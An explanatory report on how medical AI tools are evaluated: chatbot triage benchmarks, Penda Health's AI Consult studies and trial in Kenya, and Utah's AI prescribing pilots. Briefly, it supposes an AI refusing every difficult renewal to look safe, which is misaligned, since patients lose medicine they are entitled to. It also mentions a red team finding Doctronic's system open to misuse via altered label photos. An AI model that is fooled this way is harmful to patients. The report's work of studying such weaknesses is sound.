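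| Question and answer | Correct on all 60 vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, one of four letters | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording, free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's wording, one of four letters | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but the under-triage rate for the same four emergency vignettes tripled from the first row to the third. In the free-text answers, the models typically told the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis to check their glucose and ketones, get seen that day and go to the emergency department if the readings were high. The graders often recorded this as "within 24–48 hours". Across all the vignettes, 60% of the patient-style free-text answers made the advice depend on something the patient had yet to check or report, and 37% asked a question.

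Free text can also raise the score. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, three of five models recommended emergency care in every free-text answer but in no more than 24% of letter answers. Fraile Navarro and colleagues first concluded that natural conversation improves triage, but withdrew that general claim after the larger rerun.

The rerun supports OpenAI's objection to treating 51.6% as a general failure rate, but it does not clear ChatGPT Health because it did not test it. With the original prompt, the six models sent the asthma patient with abnormal measurements to the emergency department in all 12 runs. ChatGPT Health did so in only 3 of 16 responses. It also advised waiting when given the same plain version as the other models, so the format cannot explain that difference. A follow-up question also seems unlikely to have added much, since the message already contained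 the oxygen level, carbon dioxide and peak flow.

The asthma case without measurements is more debatable. The six models also under-triaged it in most runs. The three Mount Sinai doctors, working from published guidelines, had called it an emergency, but the clinician who reviewed a sample of the models' answers thought it reasonable to see a doctor without going to the emergency department. Some of the measured failure may therefore be a disagreement among doctors.

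OpenAI opened the health features to adults across the US in July, according to its *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). The January results describe an earlier version, so they cannot show whether the faults remain. Rerunning the asthma case and the paired crisis cases on the current product would be an easy way to find out.

### Why a better benchmark score may not help patients

In June 2026 OpenAI said that its free default model now performed about as well as its most advanced models on the company's own health evaluations (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*). Whether such an improvement reaches patients depends on assumptions that are seldom stated in benchmarks. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) divides these into task assumptions, which researchers can check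 by reading conversations, and outcome assumptions, which they can check only by finding out what people do afterwards.

They used Bean and colleagues' data to estimate how much each kind mattered for naming conditions:

| Conditions of the test | Score | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' full description, one message | 95% | – |
| Patients' own words, one message | 83% | 12 points |
| Patients' own words, several messages | 64% | 19 points |
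| The user's final answer counts | 34% | 30 points |

A better benchmark could include patients' own messages and longer conversations, which would expose the first two falls. It could not expose the third, because that depends on what users do with the advice. Raman and colleagues warn that the size of each fall depends on the order in which they relax the assumptions, and that the numbers come from a single study. The two kinds are also less distinct than the table suggests. If users overlook the right suggestion because the chatbot lists it among wrong ones, the developers can rewrite the answers.

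If a new model scored 100% on the doctors' descriptions, and each later step preserved the same proportion of correct answers as before, users' final score would rise from 34% to only about 36%. Halving the last loss instead, perhaps by making the advice clearer, would raise it to 49%. Real improvements would not follow this arithmetic exactly, since a better model might also ask better questions, but it shows why a benchmark already near its maximum is a poor guide to where the remaining failures are.

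Raman and colleagues propose that every benchmark come with a card stating its assumptions. They have not tested whether such cards improve decisions, but the questions are useful for any evaluation harness.

| Assumption to write down | Models tested alone | People using the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks? | Doctors who wrote the case | Members of the public |
| In what words? | A complete description | Their own, often with facts missing |
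| Over how many turns? | One | As many as the user wants |
| What happens next? | The model's answer counts as the decision | The user decides |

The team can use the differences between the columns to decide what to test next. It can check the wording and the number of turns with a modest sample of real conversations, then run a study with users to learn what they decide.

### What a harness for patients should measure

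A harness should report under-triage and over-triage separately for each level of urgency, because a chatbot can recognise every emergency and still give poor advice in less urgent cases. In one part of *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), GPT-4o recognised all 28 emergencies but gave the right advice in 19 of the 84 less urgent cases.

A tool can also have a low overall error rate but make frequent errors in the most urgent cases. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) tested two triage tools on 10,030 cases from hospital records. The better one under-triaged 13.1% of all cases but 67.1% of those in the most urgent category, nearly always by one level. The other tool, which added fixed rules, gave the same urgency rating every time the researchers repeated a case but under-triaged 29.8% of cases.

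Clinicians gave both tools their lowest or nearly lowest marks for whether they asked enough questions. A test that gives the chatbot a complete description at the start cannot measure this. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend test conversations in which the patient's answers are scripted in advance. In an invented example, the user writes, "I've been wheezy since last night and my inhaler isn't doing much." The case file also includes facts such as how many times the user has taken the inhaler and whether they can finish a sentence, and the test software reveals each one only if the chatbot asks. The software records which important questions the chatbot never asked and whether its advice became more urgent when the answers were worrying. Because the script is fixed, developers can rerun it after every change without relying on a simulated patient.

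The harness should then record the user's final decision. Researchers can ask people what they would do before and after using the chatbot to see whether it improved their decisions. It is better still to follow up later and find out what they did. Xi (2026), in a summary for 2 Minute Medicine, describes a study by Cotte and colleagues that looked at the care people intended to seek and the care they received after using a symptom checker. Its encouraging result suggests that the failures in Bean and colleagues' study are not inevitable, though the product and users were different.

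Studies with users need not be very expensive. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 in total, not counting staff time and recruitment fees. A company could afford to repeat such a study before each major release and use scripted conversations in between. It should keep the control group. Chatbot users in the study chose the right service about 44% of the time, and without a control group Bean and colleagues would not have known that people with a search engine did just as well.

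## AI Consult in Kenya, from first audit to randomised trial

Clinicians, like patients, can ignore or misread a chatbot's advice. Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, learned this from AI Consult, a program that checks clinicians' notes for mistakes during a visit. Researchers have studied AI Consult at nearly every stage, from an internal audit in 2024 to a randomised trial published in 2026, so the studies show what each kind of test can find in a single product.

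Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's supervised internship. Clinical officers treat patients of all ages. Penda had earlier added fixed rules to its record system to remind staff how to treat common conditions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that compliance with national guidelines then rose from 40% to over 90% within a year. But the rules covered few conditions, whereas a language model could comment on any case.

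### A button that clinicians often didn't press

In the first version, launched in February 2024, clinicians clicked a button to have an OpenAI model comment on the visit so far. Penda's quality team audited 100 randomly chosen cases and scored the advice from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). The team gave 64 fives, 21 fours and 14 threes, and could not score one case because the record had too little detail. It found no unsafe advice, but a sample this small cannot rule out a failure rate of a few per cent.

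The audit also showed that clinicians often ignored correct advice. Korom and colleagues say clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits, but even that seems high. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) covers 258,106 visits over the first eight months, during which use rose from 4% to 47% of visits and averaged 21.7%. The 60% may come from a later month or from the clinics that used the tool most.

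In interviews, some clinicians said they saved the tool for complex or unclear cases. This is a weakness of any tool that runs only on request, because a clinician who is confidently wrong has no reason to ask. User ratings could not reveal the problem, because only clinicians who had requested a response could rate one. They rated 31% of the responses and gave 99.5% of those a thumbs-up.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger review of the first version, with less reassuring safety results. Trained Kenyan doctors examined 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 and judged the advice potentially harmful in 115 of them (7.8%), most often because it recommended an unsuitable drug or overlooked a serious possible diagnosis. In 67 of those visits, the clinician's final notes reflected at least some of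 the harmful advice. Penda checked its follow-up records and found that no patient had come to harm.

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between this review and Penda's audit. If 7.8% of responses were harmful, a random sample of 99 would contain no harmful ones only about once in 3,000 tries. The outside doctors probably applied a stricter standard. Many of the 37 cases they called major were judgement calls, and in most of these the model had failed to object to a mistake the clinician had already made. One reviewer contributed ten of the 37. If only the major cases count, the rate is 2.5%, and an audit the size of Penda's would miss them all about 8% of the time. Auditors therefore need to define harm in writing, including whether failing to object to someone else's mistake counts.

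The larger review also came too late to influence version 2, because Penda advertised for the reviewers on 30 January 2025, the day it began giving clinicians that version.

### What green, yellow and red mean

Version 2 runs automatically, without a click. When a clinician finishes typing in an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or medications, and moves to another part, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action.

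| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concern | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concern | A bell, which the clinician may open or ignore |
| Red | Possible danger to the patient | A pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing |

The clinician can keep the original decision even after a red alert. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a yellow alert for a four-month-old boy with a fever and a blocked nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. The alert flagged his fast heart rate and suggested checking his heart. When she listened, she heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed that he had been born with a heart defect.

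The model's instructions define each colour with examples, and summarise clinical guidelines and what Penda's clinics can do. Penda has to rewrite these instructions to change when an alert appears. A rewrite meant to make one alert appear less often can stop another from appearing, so regression tests are especially useful for this kind of tool.

### Faults found before and after launch

Penda's clinical and technical staff used the new version before launch and tried to make it fail. Most of the faults they found concerned when and how often the tool interrupted people, rather than the model's medical knowledge.

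| Fault found in testing | Effect on clinicians | Penda's change |
|---|---|---|
| The tool checked the notes only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy | They had already explained the plan and felt awkward reversing it | Check whenever the clinician leaves a field |
| Acknowledging one red alert triggered another check | Pop-ups repeated while they were still typing | Stop counting an acknowledgement as a trigger |
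| Missing details of the patient's history turned alerts red too often | They would have had to write far longer histories or ignore the alerts | Set a more lenient threshold |
| A green result showed nothing on the screen | They waited in case an alert was coming | Show a green tick |

The repeating pop-ups came from two reasonable rules interacting. A clinician might be halfway through typing her notes when a red alert appears about something she entered earlier. She clicks to acknowledge it. The software treats the click as leaving the notes field, so it sends her half-written notes to the model. Because important facts are missing, the model returns another red alert. Each response is reasonable given the notes the model received, so a test that graded only the model's answers would have passed all of them.

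Penda found another fault only after launch, when staff watched clinicians at work in every clinic. Alerts were arriving too late to be useful because the software slowed down when many clinicians used it at once. Engineers rewrote part of the software and brought the average response time below three seconds. Penda might have caught this before launch by sending the system a full day's traffic, more than 8,000 requests. Users of the first version had already complained that it sometimes hung.

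Watching clinicians also showed that some wrote up their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. A warning about the prescription then came too late, however fast the software was, so Penda coached these clinicians to write as they went. User comments exposed smaller faults. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives the example of alerts about missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda does not routinely take.

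### Hidden alerts and the "left in red" rate

Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to version 2. For the other half, it ran the tool in shadow mode, storing the responses without showing them. Penda could then compare what clinicians did after seeing a red alert with what they did when the same kind of alert was hidden.

Its main measure was the "left in red" rate:

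Left in red = visits whose last response in any category was red / all visits

The categories are parts of the visit, such as the diagnosis and the treatment. When a clinician changes something, the tool checks the notes again, so the last response shows whether the model still flags the problem. Three invented visits by patients with colds show how the count works.

| Alert about an unnecessary antibiotic | Clinician's response | Last colour | Left in red? |
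|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Removes the antibiotic | Green | No |
| Visible | Acknowledges the alert and keeps the antibiotic | Red | Yes |
| Hidden in shadow mode | Keeps the antibiotic | Red | Yes |

At the start of the first month, 35% to 40% of visits in each group ended with a red alert, so clinicians who could see the alerts were doing hardly anything differently from those who couldn't. Without shadow mode, Penda might have credited the tool for the other 60% or more of visits, most of which would have ended without a red alert anyway.

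A high left in red rate could mean that the alerts were bad, that clinicians were not seeing them, or that clinicians saw them and disagreed. Penda reviewed a selection of red alerts and found them generally good, so it worked on getting clinicians to see and use them. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and coached others. Managers discussed real cases in which an alert had helped, praised clinicians who used the tool well, and told each clinician their left in red rate and how it compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the shadow group. Penda had also made the alerts faster and more reliable, so the coaching may not explain the whole drop.

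Shadow mode raises an ethical problem when the hidden alerts are right. One patient in the shadow group, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, died after a visit in which the tool had produced several hidden red alerts calling for closer checks of the heart and lungs. Penda's reviewers thought the alerts might have prevented the death. The study had a comparison group because nobody knew at the start whether showing the alerts would help patients. A study could still let a senior clinician see hidden alerts about immediate danger, though this would make the comparison less clean.

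An infant in the other group also died. The tool had recommended oxygen, but it is unclear whether the clinician saw the alert, because in those early weeks red alerts did not reliably appear and the system did not yet record acknowledgements. A missing red alert is a severe failure that software can test for automatically. The harness could enter notes showing low oxygen, then check that an alert pops up on the screen and that the system records the clinician's acknowledgement.

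### Whether a coaching target stays a good measure

Once Penda began telling clinicians their "left in red" rates, they had a reason to lower them, which they could do without giving better care. The model receives only what the clinician types. If it flags a missing examination, the clinician can examine the patient or write that the examination was normal without doing it. This is an example of what economists call Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less reliable once people treat it as a target.

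Korom and colleagues checked the colours against outside physicians' opinions of the same visits. The table gives the share of visits in which the physicians found an error.

| | Last response green | Last response yellow | Last response red |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| Tests ordered | 31% | 33% | 29% |
| Diagnosis | 21% | 35% | 46% |
| Treatment | 34% | 54% | 68% |

The colours were informative for everything except the choice of tests. However, the physicians found errors in a third of the treatments that had ended green, so a clinician with no visits that ended red could still be making many mistakes.

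The check also combines coached clinicians with the shadow group, who never saw the tool and so could not have been writing to get green ratings. A better test would compare only the coached clinicians' green visits before and after coaching. If physicians found more errors in the later green visits, clinicians would have learned to get green ratings without treating patients better.

The evidence suggests that the fall in the left in red rate partly reflected better care. Physicians also judged that clinicians with the tool made fewer errors, but treatment errors fell by only about an eighth while the left in red rate halved. That gap could arise without gaming, because many errors never turn an alert red. The share of visits that started red also fell, from 45% to 35%, which Korom and colleagues take as a sign that clinicians were learning to avoid mistakes before the tool pointed them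 out. Clinicians may also have been learning to write notes that the model would not flag. Penda's best protection was to have the care judged separately by people who did not use the rate as a target.

### Fewer errors, according to the notes

The study of version 2 covered visits to 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Korom and colleagues give the total as 39,849 visits, but their two groups, of 20,589 and 18,990, add up to 39,579. OpenAI's summary lists the first group as 20,859. The discrepancy, probably caused by two swapped digits, does not affect the results.

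A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored each part of the visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The main results cover the period from 1 March, after Penda had begun its coaching.

Korom and colleagues also calculated how many visits with the tool it takes to avoid one error. For treatment errors the number is 13.9, so the error rate fell by about 7.2 percentage points. Since this was a 12.7% relative reduction, the rate without the tool must have been about 57%. The same calculation gives the other rates.

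| | Errors without the tool | Errors with the tool | Reduction found by physicians | Reduction found by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 28% | 19% | 31.8% | 46.5% |
| Tests ordered | 35% | 31% | 10.3% | 9.9% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% | 19.4% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% | 21.5% |

Physicians found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in visits with the tool, but they still found treatment errors in about half of those visits. Some of these may reflect disagreements about good practice, since two physicians rating the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (kappa of 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

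The physicians also judged care only from the notes. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study the typical note was 600 characters long in the group using it and 490 in the other group. A fuller note can make the same care look better, particularly in the patient history, where errors fell most. It is less likely to disguise a wrong drug, so the smaller reduction in treatment errors is probably better evidence that care improved.

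Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit. Among those whose clinician had the tool, 3.8% were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference could easily be due to chance, and fewer than 40% of patients answered. What patients do after a visit can also be a misleading sign of the quality of their care. Patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than patients whose medicines were all appropriate (12.3%), perhaps because they got the drug they wanted.

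OpenAI paid for the study, selected the physicians and helped analyse the results, and several of its staff were authors. Most of the other authors were from Penda, whose product was being tested. Blind rating and random allocation protect against some of the bias this could cause, but an independent study would be stronger evidence.

### Why GPT-4.1 found a larger effect

The researchers gave GPT-4.1 the same rating instructions as the physicians. Its ratings showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. This gap appeared even though GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians slightly better than they agreed with one another, which would usually count in a model grader's favour.

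Korom and colleagues suggest Goodhart's law as one explanation. Clinicians with the tool had revised their notes in response to one OpenAI model, and another OpenAI model then graded the notes. If both models rate the same phrases and the same kind of completeness highly, the revised notes would score well even when the care had not changed. This explanation fits the finding that the gap is largest for the history, which depends most on what the clinician chooses to write down.

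The physicians' figure could also be too low. When raters make random mistakes in both groups, calling some good visits bad and some bad visits good, the groups look more alike than they are. GPT-4.1 may be a more consistent rater, which would make its estimate less affected by this. The study cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Agreement with physicians doesn't resolve this, because a grader can agree with them equally well overall and still rate one group slightly too favourably. A developer should therefore check a model grader's errors separately for notes written with and without the product.

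A grader from another company would help, and so would evidence that doesn't come from the notes, such as laboratory results, which don't improve when a clinician writes a longer note. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used on-site physicians and laboratory tests to evaluate a similar tool at two clinics in Nigeria.

### The randomised trial

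PATH (2025), a non-profit global health organisation, announced a trial of AI Consult on 11 March 2025, while Penda's own study was still running. PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025) set out in advance what the researchers would measure, which limited their freedom to pick a favourable result later. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for building the tool but had no role in the trial. Kenya's device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit.

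The results appeared in *Nature Medicine* as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). In this cluster-randomised trial, the researchers randomised groups of patients rather than individuals. Each group consisted of one clinical officer's patients, because an officer who used the tool for some patients could apply what they learned from it to others. Between April and July 2025, 103 officers at 16 clinics saw 9,691 enrolled patients, of whom 9,347 were included in the main analysis.

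Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after their visit. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or hospital care, and suffering from a missed diagnosis or an unsuitable prescription. Kenyan family physicians decided which cases counted as treatment failures, without knowing whether the officer had used AI Consult.

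| | Patients | Treatment failures |
|---|---|---|
| With AI Consult | 4,693 | 102 (2.2%) |
| Without AI Consult | 4,654 | 94 (2.0%) |

The adjusted odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08. The odds of failure are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment didn't, and the odds ratio is the odds with AI Consult divided by the odds without it. A ratio below 1 favours AI Consult, but because the interval includes 1, the trial did not show that the tool reduced treatment failure.

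### How the raw and adjusted results can disagree

The raw percentages are slightly worse with the tool, and the raw odds ratio is (102/4,591) / (94/4,560), or 1.08. The adjusted ratio suggests odds about 23% lower with the tool. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave the raw percentages, 2.2% and 2.0%, while NPR reported the adjusted result, a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant.

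Both are correct, because adjustment compares patients within the same clinic. In an invented example, treatment fails more often at the North clinic than at the South, perhaps because North's patients are sicker. Most patients seen with AI happen to attend the North clinic.

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| North clinic | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| South clinic | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
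| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The AI reduces failures by a quarter at each clinic, but it looks harmful in the combined total because it handled more of the difficult clinic's patients. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

The real groups were similarly uneven. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients seen with AI Consult and 9% of those seen without it, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. Penda's own study had split the clinicians within each clinic, which keeps such differences smaller. The trial's analysis also adjusted for differences between clinical officers, and those differences may have contributed to the reversal.

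The adjusted figure is the fairer comparison, but it is not very reliable. There were only 196 failures, an average of about 12 per clinic and two per officer, so the adjustment was based on little information about which clinics and officers had high failure rates. Estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but these are not independent confirmations, because the method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

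### Good alerts that clinicians didn't follow

The panel of family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They judged 494 definitely safe and appropriate and another 424 mostly so, or about 92% in all. They considered 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and were neutral about the rest. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinician's decision whether to follow the advice was justified in only 28.4% of cases.

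Most of the advice was good, but much of it was not fully reflected in patients' care. A developer who tested only the alerts would have seen the 92% and might have expected patients to benefit. The researchers added no incentives to use the tool, because they wanted to know how it performed in routine care. In Penda's own study, by contrast, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were 6% and 4% in the first month and rose to 16% and 13% once the coaching began, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out chance. The trial's results may therefore reflect how Penda's clinicians used AI Consult as much as the quality of its advice.

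The 92% is also the share of red alerts that were good, not the share of dangerous mistakes that the tool caught. To measure the share caught, reviewers would also have to look for mistakes in visits that ended green.

The panel separately reviewed 2,000 sets of notes and found that clinicians with the tool were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. But the specific decisions tracked in the trial differed little between the groups. Among patients with a fever of 38°C or more, 76% received antibiotics in the AI group and 79% in the other group. Diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure did not clearly differ either. Some of these comparisons were based on small numbers, but the results are another reason not to treat better notes as proof of better care.

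### What the null result leaves open

The researchers planned to enrol enough patients to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic in hindsight. Penda's study had found treatment errors in about half of all visits, but only 2% of the trial's patients had a treatment failure. Most errors evidently do not lead to treatment failure within two weeks. Many people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician does.

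Suppose instead that AI Consult reduces failures by 12.7%, the same proportion by which it reduced treatment errors in the earlier study. The failure rate would fall from 2% to about 1.75%. Under the trial's assumptions about statistical power and clustering, a trial would need about 134,000 patients to detect that difference. Bilal Mateen of PATH, who co-authored the trial, gave NPR a similar figure of 139,000. At the actual trial's pace, recruiting that many patients would take more than three years, and Penda would probably have replaced the model by then.

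The trial's best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The tests during development could not have supplied that range, because they examined alerts and notes rather than what happened to patients. But the trial would have been a poor way to discover the repeating pop-ups or the slow responses. If those faults had remained, they could have weakened the tool's effect without anyone learning why.

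The researchers attributed no serious harm to AI Consult, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. The model cost about four cents per patient. If the best estimate of the tool's effect is right, Penda would pay about $8 in model fees for each treatment failure avoided. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient with the tool, which would more than cover the fees, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance. The typical visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, although in Penda's earlier study visits with the tool had taken about three minutes longer.

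A clinic could reasonably use AI Consult on this evidence if it keeps watching for harm, but the evidence does not justify a company claiming that the tool improves patients' health. Agweyu and colleagues plan to release the anonymised notes, the model's responses and the expert ratings from the 2,000 visits the panel reviewed. Developers could turn the clearest mistakes into regression tests and run a new model on them in an afternoon, but they would still have to find out whether clinicians follow its advice.

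## Utah's AI prescribing pilots

AI Consult only advised clinicians, who decided what to prescribe. Two companies in Utah are testing AI systems that will eventually issue prescriptions before a doctor sees them. Doctronic's system renews prescriptions for common medicines, and Nolla Health's writes new prescriptions for acne. In both pilots, doctors check every prescription at first and only a sample later. Patients' safety therefore depends partly on how many of a system's failures doctors can find by checking a few hundred cases.

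Both pilots rely on waivers from state rules. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains that the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the state created in 2024, can suspend particular requirements for a limited time while a company tests a product and the state gathers data. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law doesn't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. Both pilots gather much of their safety evidence after launch, an approach the FDA has also proposed for generative AI devices.

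### What the two systems may prescribe

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms of the first pilot. The parties signed it in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. The pilot runs for 12 months and may be extended once, by up to 12 more. Doctronic's AI may renew any of 192 listed medicines for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. The list includes vitamins and hay fever tablets, but also the blood thinner apixaban and verapamil, the heart drug that the NHS prescription checker wrongly advised stopping immediately.

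A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The AI looks for a newer prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. It then asks what the medicine is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and blood tests. If the answers fit its guidelines, it sends the renewal to a pharmacy. It must pass the case to a doctor if Surescripts shows a different dose, the answers conflict or the case is complicated. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor. An AI grader reviews every conversation.

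Nolla launched its pilot in October 2026. Utah residents aged 18 or over fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles with a phone. Within 10 to 15 minutes the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026). *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin.

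Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written, whereas Nolla's has to decide whether the patient has acne and which drug to use. But a badly chosen acne cream will usually do less harm than a wrongly renewed blood thinner.

### How human review shrinks

| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors approve each prescription before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients, with two doctors for each |
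| Doctors review every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient, at least weekly |
| Doctors review a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every escalation or side effect |

The Nolla column follows the company's announcement. Bruce describes the last stage as a weekly sample, which would catch a new fault sooner than a monthly one.

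The signed agreement sets Doctronic's first phase at 250 patients in total, although the law firm Dinsmore, in *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, describes it as 250 renewals in each class of drug. The list has 192 drugs, so 250 patients is little more than one per drug on average, and doctors may finish the phase without seeing any renewals of some drugs.

Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft Utah law, published on 24 November, that would define "meaningful" review. A licensed provider would have to evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. Only the first stage of each pilot seems to meet that definition.

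### Reports to the state and grounds for stopping

Each month, Doctronic must tell the state how many requests its AI approved and refused, how many of each were reviewed by doctors, and how often the doctors agreed with the AI. It must also report complaints, any patient harm it learns of, and excerpts from a random sample of cases. The refusal figures are useful because an AI that turned down every difficult request would look safe while leaving patients without their medicine.

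The agreement names the measures for each phase, such as how often doctors and the AI agree, but sets no pass marks and no failure rate at which the pilot must stop. If Doctronic breaks its obligations, the state can demand a plan to fix the breach, and the agreement becomes void if the plan is inadequate. Either side can end the pilot at any time and for any reason. The state can therefore act quickly, but it has not committed in advance to what would make it act. Zhou recommends making that kind of commitment for decisions about releases.

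The first stage of Nolla's pilot must last at least four weeks, and the second at least eight. To advance, the pilot needs 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. These requirements determine when doctors may review less, not when the pilot must stop.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), its contract with Nolla, also requires reports and provides for state-vetted outside auditors. Nolla can give the auditors de-identified patient data so that they can check its statistics. Nolla's terms of service may not limit its legal liability for harm. If a change in the law undermines the agreement and the parties cannot agree on an amendment, the pilot ends. Doctronic's agreement does not provide for outside auditors. It requires the reviewing doctors to hold a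 Utah licence but does not require them to be independent of the company.

### Results so far

The state posted an update about three months after Doctronic's launch, in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. It had received two monthly reports and had not been told of any serious safety incidents. Doctronic had analysed the cases in which its AI and the doctors disagreed, and rated them from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". The pilot was still in its first phase, and the state had no robust evidence of benefits.

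The update omits the number of renewals and disagreements, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate. The lack of incidents is also weak evidence about the AI alone, because a doctor had to authorise every request. The disagreements are better evidence, since they include mistakes that might have reached patients in a later phase.

An outside red team found that Doctronic's system was potentially vulnerable to deliberate misuse. The state concluded that the safeguards greatly limit the risk to typical users and that hard stops prevent the unauthorised supply of controlled substances. These conclusions are less reassuring about people who lie to the system, for instance by sending an altered photograph of a label, because drugs that are not controlled substances can also be dangerous.

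Before the pilot, Doctronic's main evidence was a retrospective accuracy review of 500 urgent-care video visits. Its AI gave the same main diagnosis as the clinician in 81% of cases and a matching treatment plan in 99.2%. Deseret News (2026) cited the second figure in its coverage of the launch. But the study covered urgent care, which is a different task from renewing long-term medicines, and Doctronic's co-founder, Matt Pavelle, co-wrote it.

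Nolla must spend at least 12 weeks in its first two stages, so it cannot start reviewing only a sample before late December 2026.

### Doctors' objections and the companies' case

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter urging the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. The board had learned of the pilot only after it went live. The members argued that every renewal requires a fresh clinical judgement about the dose, side effects, interactions with other drugs and whether the medicine still works, and that without one, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

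The state refused the next day, saying a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. This is a good answer for the first phase, but the board's objection applies mainly to the later phases. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, made that point in May, warning that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous".

A commentator in Drug Topics (2026), a magazine for pharmacists, also objected that Doctronic's AI cannot measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, while a pharmacist can. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the state's AI office considered whether to require access to patients' electronic health records. It weighed the advantages of access against how much information American clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription.

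That comparison is sensible because patients do not always get a careful consultation without the AI. Doctronic argues in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. If so, an AI that asks about side effects and new illnesses might be more thorough than ordinary practice. The state could test this by having doctors review a sample of ordinary renewals in the same way as the AI's, without knowing which are which, but the agreement does not require it.

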